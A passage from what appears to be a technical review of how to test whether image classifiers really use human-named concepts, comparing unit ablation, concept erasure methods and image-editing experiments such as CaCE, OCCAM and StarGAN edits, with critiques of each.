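Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial scatterplots whose causal direction was known, then tested it on 100 real pairs of causes and effects. It classified the direction correctly for 79% of them, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. They then applied it to photographs of 20 kinds of object. For each kind, they plotted the scores of 512 ResNet units against the output for the object, and picked out the units that looked most like causes of the object's presence and those that looked most like effects.

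They expected the effects to be mainly parts of the object, such as wheels, which are in the image because the car is. They blacked out either the object or its surroundings and recorded how much each unit's score changed. In all 20 classes, blacking out the object changed the scores of the top 1% of apparent effects more than those of the top 1% of apparent causes. With the top 20% of units, this held in 16 classes. They found no consistent pattern for the surroundings. If the classes were independent, 20 out of 20 would happen by chance about once in a million times. The true probability is higher because the classes share the same units and many of the same photographs.

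The method's results concern the world that produced the photographs, however. Lopez-Paz and colleagues stress that the scores don't cause one another, since they are all computed from the same pixels, and that they only stand in for real objects. Inside the system, the influence may even run the other way. They describe the object-recognition network as built on top of the 512 units, in which case the unit for wheels contributes to the output for "car", although in the world the wheels are there because of the car. The method would probably count stripes as an effect of "zebra", which is correct about zebras but doesn't show whether a given classifier uses stripes.

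The method also depends on assumptions about noise and hidden common causes. Lopez-Paz notes in *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the thesis that presents this work, that the assumptions behind causal inference algorithms are hard to verify in practice. Hidden common causes are very likely here, because the type of scene affects almost everything in a photograph.

### Class labels as instruments

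Economists often handle a hidden confounder with an instrument, a third quantity that affects the supposed cause but is unrelated to the confounder. They use only the variation in the supposed cause that comes from the instrument, because that variation is free of confounding. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) applies this idea to concept bottleneck models, with the class label as the instrument.

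The confounder they have in mind affects both the picture and the people who label it. One photograph in CUB shows a pelagic cormorant in greenish light, and the annotator marked its back as definitely green, which is rare for the species. A network trained on such labels may learn to report the colour of the light. Write c for the annotator's label, d for the part of the concept that depends on the species y, and u for the confounder:

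d = f(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

If u is unrelated to the species, averaging the labels over all photographs of a species removes the effect of the light and leaves f(y) plus a constant. The method therefore replaces every label with the average for its species, trains a network to predict these averages from the photographs, and then uses the network's predictions to predict the species. For the cormorant, the predicted value for "green back" was 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12.

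On artificial data that followed their assumptions, the estimated concepts came closer to the true ones. The estimates became exact, given enough data, only if the confounder and the class affected separate dimensions. On CUB, the share of photographs with the right species among the top five predictions rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

The method assumes that the class influences the concepts and not the other way round, which is plausible for animals. It also assumes that the confounder is unrelated to the class, which is much less plausible. Ducks are usually on water and zebras on grassland, so light and background differ between classes. If shadows in tall grass lead annotators to overlook or imagine stripes, and zebras stand in tall grass more often than other animals, the zebra average will include that error.

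The gain in accuracy also has a simpler explanation. Species averages are very similar to CUB's by-class labels, which a network can predict by recognising the species first. The species is then easier to predict from these averages. Bahadori and Heckerman remove noise from the labels, but they also remove every true difference between photographs of the same species. For example, a zebra whose stripes are hidden in shadow gets the same target for "striped" as any other zebra.

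## Experiments that change the network's activations

In the earlier example, where the zebra logit depends on stripes alone, an experiment could show directly that the network doesn't use grass. If we set the grass activation to zero, leave the stripes activation unchanged and run the rest of the network, the logit stays the same.

Researchers call this kind of removal an ablation. Choosing which direction to remove is hard in a real network, because every concept vector depends on the method used to fit it. Many experiments avoid this problem by removing single units, and test whether the units that respond most strongly to a class are also the ones that matter for the output.

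### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. If the classes are equally large, the numerator is the unit's class shift for its top class. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean for every class, and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 3 for zebras and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5.

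The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In convolutional networks, they removed a feature map, which holds a unit's outputs for all positions in the image. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

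The index doesn't account for the size of a unit's activations or the weights that later layers give them, which together determine the effect of removing the unit. A unit that averages 0.03 for zebras and 0.01 for every other class also has an index of 0.5, but setting it to zero changes very little. A unit with the same mean for every class can be essential, for instance if it detects edges that later layers combine into stripes.

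Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading. But they didn't measure selectivity for features such as stripes, and said it was unclear whether their results would hold for such features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. If accuracy falls by 23 percentage points in one class out of 365, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. They trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and removed one unit at a time. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered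 accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

The largest of 365 drops can exaggerate a unit's importance, because almost any disturbance will hurt some class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions. They rotated the layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The largest drops were smaller than when they removed single units, even though both methods removed the same amount of activation on average, because rotation preserves the activations' total size.

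More selective units tended to cause larger maximum drops. Zhou and colleagues describe this relationship as strong, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded drops as negative numbers. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in the units' ranks, so "weak" seems more accurate. Barrett and colleagues add that many highly selective units were unimportant for every class.

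The correlation uses the largest drop across all classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the class with the largest drop isn't always the one the unit is selective for.

Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments is more informative about class shifts. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class would lose the most accuracy without that unit. After training on units from three networks, it chose the right class for 38% of the units in two others. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time, though always choosing a class that often loses the most accuracy would do better. The classes a unit responds to therefore seem to be a fair guide to which class depends on it, even if the strength of its selectivity doesn't predict well how much that class depends on it.

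Removing groups of units had much larger effects. When the researchers removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most, the class lost about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units changed almost nothing. If they chose the units and measured the drops on the same images, these figures are somewhat too high, but the difference from random removal is large.

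How much a single unit matters also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained one version with dropout in the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. The maximum drops in that layer became much smaller because the training had spread the information about each class over many units. Such a network may still need to detect beds to recognise bedrooms, but no single unit is indispensable. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use what the unit responds to.

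### Training networks with less or more selectivity

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks. These are the results for a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

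| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from ordinary training |

Accuracy began to drop once the mean selectivity fell below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but lowered it only slightly. A ResNet20 lost about 2 points when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level, and a network similar to VGG16 lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell to a tenth. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and did so in the ResNet18 even at the smallest α tested.

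These experiments are good evidence that a network can classify images well without strongly selective units, but not that ordinary networks ignore their selective units. A network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently. Similarly, a network trained on zebra photographs with the stripes painted over would probably learn to recognise zebras by their shape, but that wouldn't mean other networks ignore stripes.

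The results also apply to single units rather than to directions. In the last layer, activations along some directions must differ between classes. The zebra logit minus the horse logit is a projection of the last-layer activations (plus a constant), and in an accurate classifier it must be positive for most zebras and negative for most horses. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the direction with the highest selectivity. In most layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so training had not simply moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, so a concept vector there could have a large class shift even though the individual units did not.

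Ordinary training produces class-selective units, which is puzzling if networks can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block.

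They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = −20. Networks penalised from the start ended up clearly less accurate, but those penalised only after the first epoch or later did almost as well as ordinary networks. When the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

Ablation gave similar results. In the early and middle blocks, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, although removing units in random order was worse at every stage. In the last block, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. This fits with neural collapse, in which the last layer's class weights align with its class means.

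Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network as a remnant of the first epochs of training. They suspect that a new network is nearly linear and that its later layers use these units as a crude shortcut, but they haven't established the mechanism. A penalty as strong as α = −20 could disrupt a newly initialised network for reasons that have little to do with selectivity, and strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs was harmful too. If they are right, a class shift in an early layer may partly reflect how the network learned rather than how it now classifies images.

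### Removing concepts from a score built out of them

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a way to extend ablation from units to concepts. If a network relies on units that are selective for curves, removing one of them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective units. If the network relies instead on directions that combine many units, removing those directions should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. This test is more demanding than a comparison of overall accuracy because the researcher must predict the effect on particular images.

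*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* reports a large removal experiment with concept vectors. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing its encoding h(x) with the encoding t_k of each class name. The method in the paper, EZPC, replaces this comparison with a sum over 4,751 concepts:

score(x, k) = Σ_j (v_j · h(x)) (v_j · t_k)

Each term multiplies the image's score on a concept by the class name's score on the same concept. The term for "a red head" is large if both the photograph and the word "cardinal" score high on it. The researchers took 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, subtracted the largest terms from the score and checked whether the predicted class changed:

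| Terms removed | Mean fall in the score | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 0.03 | 5.9% |
| Largest three | 0.08 | 9.9% |
| Largest five | 0.13 | 13.2% |
| Largest ten | 0.23 | 16.9% |
| Ten at random | Close to 0 | 1.4% |

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* presents the gap between 16.9% and 1.4% as evidence that CLIP causally uses these concepts. But the score is a sum, so subtracting its ten largest terms must lower it more than subtracting ten typical ones. Shuffling the concepts' names, so that the vector for "a red head" was labeled "a lettuce", would not change any figure in the table.

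A comparison with random concepts is therefore a very weak test. For class shifts, a more useful test would be to remove ten concepts that also have high average scores for the class but small terms in the sum. If removing them rarely changed the prediction, this would show that a concept can have a high average score without contributing much to the decision.

After losing their ten largest terms, 83% of predictions stayed the same. The concepts overlap heavily, so if "a red head" is removed, "a red crest on the head" can supply nearly the same evidence. The average cosine between two of EZPC's concept vectors was 0.75, and half of the images had at least 190 terms above 0.01.

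#### When dependence is built in

When EZPC replaces CLIP as the classifier, every term affects the score because the score consists of the terms, so no removal experiment is needed to show this. The same is true of a concept bottleneck model with a linear last step. It remains uncertain whether the terms also describe CLIP, and whether they match the concepts they are named after.

EZPC chose the same class as CLIP for 93% of images with 100 ImageNet classes, but for only 72% with all 1,000. When they disagree, EZPC explains a prediction that CLIP didn't make. Even when they agree, the explanation isn't unique. CLIP compares h(x) and t_k directly, whereas EZPC's score is h(x)′AA′t_k, where the columns of A are the concept vectors. Many different matrices have the same product AA′ and would therefore give the same predictions, but they would divide the score among the concepts differently.

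EZPC's training penalises concept vectors that move away from CLIP's encodings of their phrases. Without this penalty, EZPC matched CLIP's accuracy slightly better, but the concept vectors drifted from their original meanings. With it, the average cosine between a concept vector and its own phrase was 0.65, which the researchers regard as a sign that the vectors kept their meaning. However, two different phrases from the list had an average cosine of 0.69 in CLIP, so a value of 0.65 doesn't show that a vector is closer to its own phrase than to others. The highest-scoring images are more reassuring, since they showed birds for "large wings" and buildings for "large buildings".

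### Evidence for "dog" and evidence for "beagle"

A concept can raise a class's logit and still have no influence on the prediction, because it raises the logit of the closest competitor just as much. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore explain the difference between two logits. For a beagle that a network might confuse with an English foxhound, they take

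M = (beagle logit) − (foxhound logit)

and divide M among ten concepts. The concepts come from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's activations as a sum of ten concept vectors v_i with weights u_i that can't be negative. As with a sparse autoencoder, a person has to name the concepts afterwards.

To assign a share of M to each concept, the researchers use integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline in which all the weights are zero, raises them steadily to their actual values and adds up the effect of each concept along the way. They work in the layer before the output, and if only a linear step follows, the result has a simple form:

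importance of concept i = u_i (v_i · w_beagle) − u_i (v_i · w_foxhound)

The first product is the concept's contribution to the beagle logit, and the second is its contribution to the foxhound logit. Each is a concept score multiplied by a sensitivity. Two invented concepts show how a strong concept can matter less than a weak one:

| Concept | Weight | Sensitivity of beagle logit | Sensitivity of foxhound logit | Effect on M |
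|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2 |
| Beagle's ears | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The dog's face adds 3.0 to the beagle logit, far more than the ears, but most of this cancels out when the network compares beagles with foxhounds, so the face doesn't help much to separate the two. Beagles would still have a large class shift on "dog's face" compared with all other ImageNet images, and the concept helps the network rule out buses and teapots.

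Visser and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a ResNet50 for beagles and foxhounds, which the network often confuses. Several important concepts raised both logits, and the researchers interpret these concepts as general evidence for dogs or hounds. One concept extracted from beagle images favoured the foxhound. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, a less similar breed, more of the same ten concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

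To check the rankings, they removed concepts and measured how M changed. One version sets the concept's weight to zero and rebuilds the activations from the other concepts. If the rest of the network is linear, this changes M by exactly the importance that the formula assigns, so the test can't fail. The other version leaves out the rebuilding and subtracts from the original activations their component along the concept vector:

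new activations = h − (h · v) v, where v has length 1

This is a better check, because the original activations contain information that the ten concepts don't capture and the concept vectors overlap. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved M in the expected direction more than removing two random ones did. The advantage over an ordinary ranking, which considers only one class's logit, was clearest for concepts that favour the competing class, which an ordinary ranking isn't designed to find.

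Visser and colleagues also measured whether removing the top two concepts affected the choice between the two classes or the evidence for a broader group:

specificity = (change in M) / (change in M + change in the group's margin)

Both changes are absolute values, and the group's margin compares all classes in the group, such as all dog classes, with all other classes. A specificity of 0.5 means that the two changes were equal. For beagles and foxhounds, specificity was low when the group was "dog", so the removal also weakened the evidence that the animal was a dog. Specificity tended to be higher for broader groups and for less similar competitors, and this held across 12 target classes from different parts of ImageNet. The changes suggest that the network represents the two breeds largely through what they share, but they don't confirm what any particular concept depicts.

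### Concepts that can replace each other

Suppose that a network predicts "zebra" whenever it detects stripes or a zebra's mane, and that a photograph shows both. Erasing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged. In an experiment that removes one concept at a time, neither would appear necessary, even though they are the only concepts the network uses to predict "zebra".

Canizales and colleagues deal with this by searching for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that is sufficient to keep the prediction when everything else on the list is erased, and from which no concept can be dropped. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction, again with no concept to spare. (Here "contrastive" refers to any change of prediction and not to one particular competitor.) The two kinds of set reveal how the concepts combine:

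| The network needs | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes or mane | {stripes}, {mane} | {stripes, mane} |
| Stripes and mane | {stripes, mane} | {stripes}, {mane} |

Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. If they shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. One of the search algorithms uses this fact to find both kinds of explanation together.

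Showing that {stripes} is sufficient would require testing every combination of the other concepts, which is infeasible because a list of 300 concepts gives 2²⁹⁹ combinations. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction, so one run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They report evidence that supports this assumption, but it could fail for similar classes. For example, Visser and colleagues extracted a concept from beagle images and found that it favours foxhounds. Restoring such a concept might change the network's prediction from beagle to foxhound.

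The researchers applied the method to five classifiers, using photographs of animals and vehicles as well as satellite images. Some of the sufficient sets contained only the setting. For example, "harbour" was enough to keep the prediction "ship", and "forest" was enough for "deer". These results suggest that the network uses the background, but the activations may still contain other information after the other concepts are erased. The researchers' own erasure method, Ortho, changes only the scores of the listed concepts and keeps every part of the activations that is perpendicular to all of the concept vectors. An antler shape can therefore remain if it isn't on the list and the listed concepts don't capture it. The prediction "deer" may then depend on the antler shape as well as on "forest".

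A single image can also have hundreds of explanations, as the widest search found for images that a ResNet18 correctly classified as cars. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each sufficient set recurs across all the images that show the same behaviour, such as trucks that a network misclassifies. A set that recurs in most of these images is more likely to reflect how the network recognises the class than a set that explains only one, which may be a coincidence. Sets that recur often can still be redundant with each other, as {stripes} and {mane} are.

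### How the method of removal affects the result

"Erasing grass" can mean several different operations, and they can give opposite answers about the same network. Take the earlier model again, in which the activations measure stripes and grass with a correlation of 0.8, and the logit equals the amount of stripes. A photograph has activations (1.5, 2):

| How grass is removed | Activations afterwards | Logit |
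|---|---|---|
| Not removed | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 |
| Subtract the component along (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Subtract the component along the Fisher discriminant, (−0.8, 1) | (1.89, 1.51) | 1.89 |
| Remove everything that linearly predicts grass | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 |

Only the second row correctly shows that the network doesn't use grass. In the third row, the logit rises because the fitted vector for grass also contains a negative amount of stripes. In the last row, the logit falls steeply because stripes predict grass in this collection. Removing every linear trace of grass therefore means subtracting the amount of stripes expected from the grass, which reduces the stripes from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.1.

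LEACE, one of the three erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues compare, performs the operation in the last row. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their covariance with the concept's labels zero, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards. This is useful for hiding a concept, but as a test of what a classifier uses, it is subject to the confounding that an intervention is meant to avoid, because its effect depends on which concepts occur together in the images used to fit it.

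Ortho sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero, keeps the scores of all the other listed concepts and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. With C as the matrix of concept vectors, h as the activations and t as the list of desired scores, the new activations are

r = h − C(C′C)⁺(C′h − t)

If stripes and grass are both on the list, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives the correct second row. But when concept vectors overlap, setting one score to zero while keeping another fixed can require large changes to the activations. For example, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activations (1, 0.5), both scores are 1. To bring the first score to zero and keep the second at 1, Ortho has to move the activations to (0, 1.25), which more than doubles the second activation. If the logit depends only on the second activation, it rises sharply when Ortho erases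 the first concept, even though moving the activations along that concept's vector wouldn't change the logit.

The remaining method, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations as a sparse sum of concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. This also discards everything that the concept list doesn't cover. With the VGG19 networks, the rebuilt activations often changed the prediction even when no concept had been erased, so the researchers had to drop SPLiCE for those networks.

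For the correctly classified cars, the average number of explanations per image depended heavily on the erasure method, even with the same search algorithm:

| Erasure method | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | 548 | 1,602 |
| SPLiCE | 92 | 56 |
| LEACE | None found in time | 167 |

Part of the difference comes from computing time, since LEACE is slow and each search ran for at most ten hours. But Ortho and SPLiCE both produced results, and one found almost 30 times as many contrastive explanations as the other. In these experiments, "necessary" and "sufficient" therefore mean necessary or sufficient under a particular method of erasing concepts.

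Even a removal along the right direction can produce activations that no photograph would. In the model above, images with a stripes activation of 1.5 have an average grass activation of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so setting grass to 0 puts it two standard deviations below that average. This doesn't affect a logit that is linear and ignores grass, but if the removal is in a middle layer, later layers might respond to the unusual combination itself. The replacement value matters for the same reason. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, which may be because many units output zero for most images.

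A fair control also removes an equally large component of the activations, but in another direction. A random direction usually removes much less than a concept vector does. In a layer with 2,048 activations, it typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with an image's activations, so removing it changes them by about 2% of their length, while removing a concept vector with a cosine of 0.3 changes them by 30%. Removing the concept would therefore probably lower the network's performance more even if the network had no particular use for it. If erasing "grassy" lowers the zebra logit much more than an equally large control does, the later layers probably do use that direction. Testing whether real grass moves the activations along it requires edited photographs.

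## Experiments that change the image

Suppose we edit the grass out of a zebra photograph and run the network again. A drop in the "grassy" score shows that the score responds to grass, while a drop in the zebra logit shows that the output depends on grass, whatever route the information takes through the layers. The logit test needs no concept vector, so it avoids the problems of fitting and erasing one. But the edited picture must differ from the original only in its grass, which is hard to do with real photographs.

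### Pictures with a known answer

Goyal and colleagues therefore began with pictures that they could edit exactly. Their causal concept effect (CaCE) treats an image as the output of a process g, which takes a list of concepts and some random noise:

image = g(C₀, C₁, …, C_k, ε)

The intervention do(C₀ = 1) sets the concept C₀ to 1 and leaves the other concepts and the noise unchanged. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the difference in the classifier's mean output between do(C₀ = 1) and do(C₀ = 0). It depends on g, the process that generates the image, as well as on the classifier, because a car pasted into a street scene may not have the same effect as a real one. The definition also assumes that one concept can change alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

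Each picture in Goyal and colleagues' simplest data set shows one red or green bar, which the network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. They trained networks on versions of the data set in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees, then recoloured each test bar and recorded how much the output changed.

For comparison, they calculated two measures that need no edited pictures. One was the TCAV score. The other, ConExp, is the mean output for red bars minus the mean output for green bars, which is CaCE without the do-operator. The table adds the class shift that a perfect "red" score would have, which follows from the shares in the first column:

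| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Class shift on "red" | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network that classified every bar correctly and ignored colour would have ConExp values of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98. The observed values are almost the same, so ConExp mostly measures the correlation between colour and orientation in the pictures.

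In another version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero. A perfect "red" score would still have a class shift of 0.80, much larger than the 0.49 in the second row of the table, where colour did affect the output.

TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 for this network too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the high score. Sign counting may also have contributed. A TCAV score isn't an effect size, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.00 in the first row doesn't measure an error. But a reader would wrongly conclude from the TCAV score that colour mattered.

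More realistic pictures gave similar results. For coloured handwritten digits, ConExp was between 1.6 and 2.1 times the true effect. In another test, the researchers pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. When the object appeared in 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers, its true effect was 0.13 and ConExp was 0.23. The researchers chose these two scenes because networks often confuse them. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the object's true effect was zero. Whether a network uses a correlated concept therefore depends partly on how hard the classes are to tell apart without it, which a class shift can't show.

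### Generative models as editors

The process g is unknown for ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues approximate it with a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short code, then generates a new image from that code, a class label and a concept label. They use it to generate pairs of images from the same random code and class label, one with the concept and one without. They also use it to encode a real image and regenerate it with the concept label reversed, then compare the classifier's outputs for the real and regenerated images.

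| Pictures | True effect | Pairs of new images | Redrawn real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, red 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The pairs of new images gave estimates close to the true effect, while redrawing real images often recovered only about half of it, or much less. This may be because the code for a red bar still contains some information about its colour, so the redrawn bar isn't fully green. The underestimate matters because only redrawing real images can explain how a particular photograph was classified.

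The autoencoder learns from the classifier's own training images, so it can also learn their correlations and add cars whenever it is used to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class label should have a large effect, and for the digits it did, at 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a label assigned to images at random should have no effect, and the result was 0.003. These checks can reveal an autoencoder that is too weak or too noisy. But an autoencoder that always changed cars and bicycles together could pass both, because the random label isn't correlated with anything.

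The true effect is unknown for photographs of celebrities' faces, so another generative model, StarGAN, provided the reference. The test measured how much blond hair affected a classifier of men and women trained on photographs in which 99% of the women and 50% of the men were blond. The estimated effect was 0.174 from redrawn images, 0.176 from StarGAN and 0.376 from ConExp. The agreement between the first two is encouraging, but both models could be making the same mistake, such as altering make-up along with hair colour.

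### Removing objects from photographs

Newer image models can remove a named object from almost any photograph. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, combine three of them to explain classifiers whose inner layers are inaccessible. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a photograph, a segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model replaces the outlined area with plausible background. The contribution of concept k to the classification of image x is

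s(x, k) = p(x) − p(x without k)

where p is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. Every removal goes into a database of linked facts, which can then return, for example, the average drop caused by removing "beak" from all images classified as macaws. The method uses no concept scores.

Russo and colleagues tested three classifiers on 15,380 images each. Removing a concept lowered the class probability by 47% to 52% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94% to 96%. For a competing method that, unlike theirs, has access to the inner layers, the figures were 44% to 49% and 84% to 88%. Both averages count any rise in probability as zero, so edits that moved the probability up and down at random would also produce an average drop.

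The larger problem is that many of the concepts are the object itself. In the report on macaws, removing "parrot", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage" lowered the probability by a very large amount, while removing "beak" or "eye" lowered it only slightly. The report, written by a language model, concludes that the classifier relies on high-level cues rather than on the beak or the eyes. But an outline of "parrot" presumably covers the whole bird, including its beak and eyes, so removing it would lower the probability whichever part the classifier used. The evaluation excluded only outlines that covered at least 99% of the picture.

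Inpainting could also lower the probability by leaving visible traces. Russo and colleagues argue against this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two image collections. The distance between the original and edited images was small (0.76 and 1.20 on two data sets), but individual edits could still leave traces. Even a convincing edit, such as a bush in place of the parrot, could be evidence for another class. A better control would be to inpaint an area of the same size that doesn't contain the concept.

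A further test on CLIP and similar models adjusted the ranking for the size of each outline and removed each model's three most influential concepts from the images. Accuracy fell from 64–78% to 7–14%. For "volleyball", the influential concepts included hair and, for one model, "youth". The inpainting model can hardly remove youth without removing the player, so even here the concept names are a poor guide to what it removed.

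#### Do importance and output fall together?

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured both a concept's importance to a classifier and the classifier's output after the concept was edited out of the image. They paired 41 concepts with ImageNet classes, such as "dotted" with dalmatians and "grass" with golf balls. For each pair, they prompted an image model to remove the concept from 50 photographs of the class while changing as little else as possible. They then ran the original and edited photographs through four classifiers.

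Visual-TCAV measures a concept's importance by adding up how much each part of a layer contributed to the class's output, counting only the parts that match the concept vector. Like relevance in PCX, it combines the concept's presence with its effect on the output. Across concepts and classifiers, larger drops in importance accompanied larger drops in class probability (rank correlation 0.656).

This is evidence that the importance values respond to real changes in the picture and that these changes matter to the classifier. But some of the agreement probably comes from how importance is measured. If an edit lowers the class's output for any reason, such as damage to the picture, there is less output to attribute to the concept, so its importance tends to fall too. In several pairs, such as "honeycombed" for honeycombs and "glass" for beer glasses, the concept is also nearly impossible to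 remove cleanly. The result doesn't transfer directly to class shifts, which contain no information about the output.

Most of the changes in importance were close to zero, in some cases because the importance was already low before editing. Grass, for example, had an importance of only 0.008 for golf balls, compared with 0.049 for plastic, although many golf balls are photographed on grass.

The result also depended on which pictures were used to fit the concept vectors. Astolfi and colleagues fitted some vectors to real example pictures and others to pictures from three image generators. After the same removals, importance fell by an average of 0.031 with the vectors from real pictures, but by 0.013 to 0.016 with those from generated pictures. Before removal, the importance of "spotted" for dalmatians was 0.171 with the vector from real pictures and at most 0.032 with those from generated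 pictures. A small change after an edit can therefore mean that the vector doesn't capture the concept, even if the classifier uses it.

### How many decisions change

CaCE averages changes in the output. Bjøru and colleagues instead ask how often an edit changes the decision. In one of their examples, a classifier labels CelebA photographs of celebrities as young or old, and they calculate the probability that grey hair is sufficient for "old":

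P(classified as old after do(grey hair) | hair not grey, classified as young)

The photographs were edited with StarGAN. Giving people grey hair changed the classification for 32% of the photographs, adding glasses changed it for 0.2%, and removing make-up changed it for none. The effect of grey hair was much larger for men (58%) than for women (18%). A class shift on "grey hair" couldn't show this, because it compares existing old and young faces without measuring the classifier's response.

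The measure depends on where the threshold lies. An edit that lowers the probability of "young" from 0.51 to 0.49 counts fully, whereas one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't count at all. The measure can therefore be low even when edits change the probability a lot, if the change doesn't cross the threshold.

For a second classifier, which labels faces as attractive or not, Bjøru and colleagues compared the results with TCAV. Both sets of results cover only photographs that the classifier had labelled as not attractive. The edits were limited to young people, whereas the TCAV scores include people of all ages:

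| Edit | Changed to "attractive", women / men | TCAV score, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 3% / 0.3% | 0.995 / 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 9% / 21% | 0.011 / 0.011 |
| Remove a big nose | 57% / 15% | 0.745 / 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 35% / 31% | 0.660 / 0.646 |

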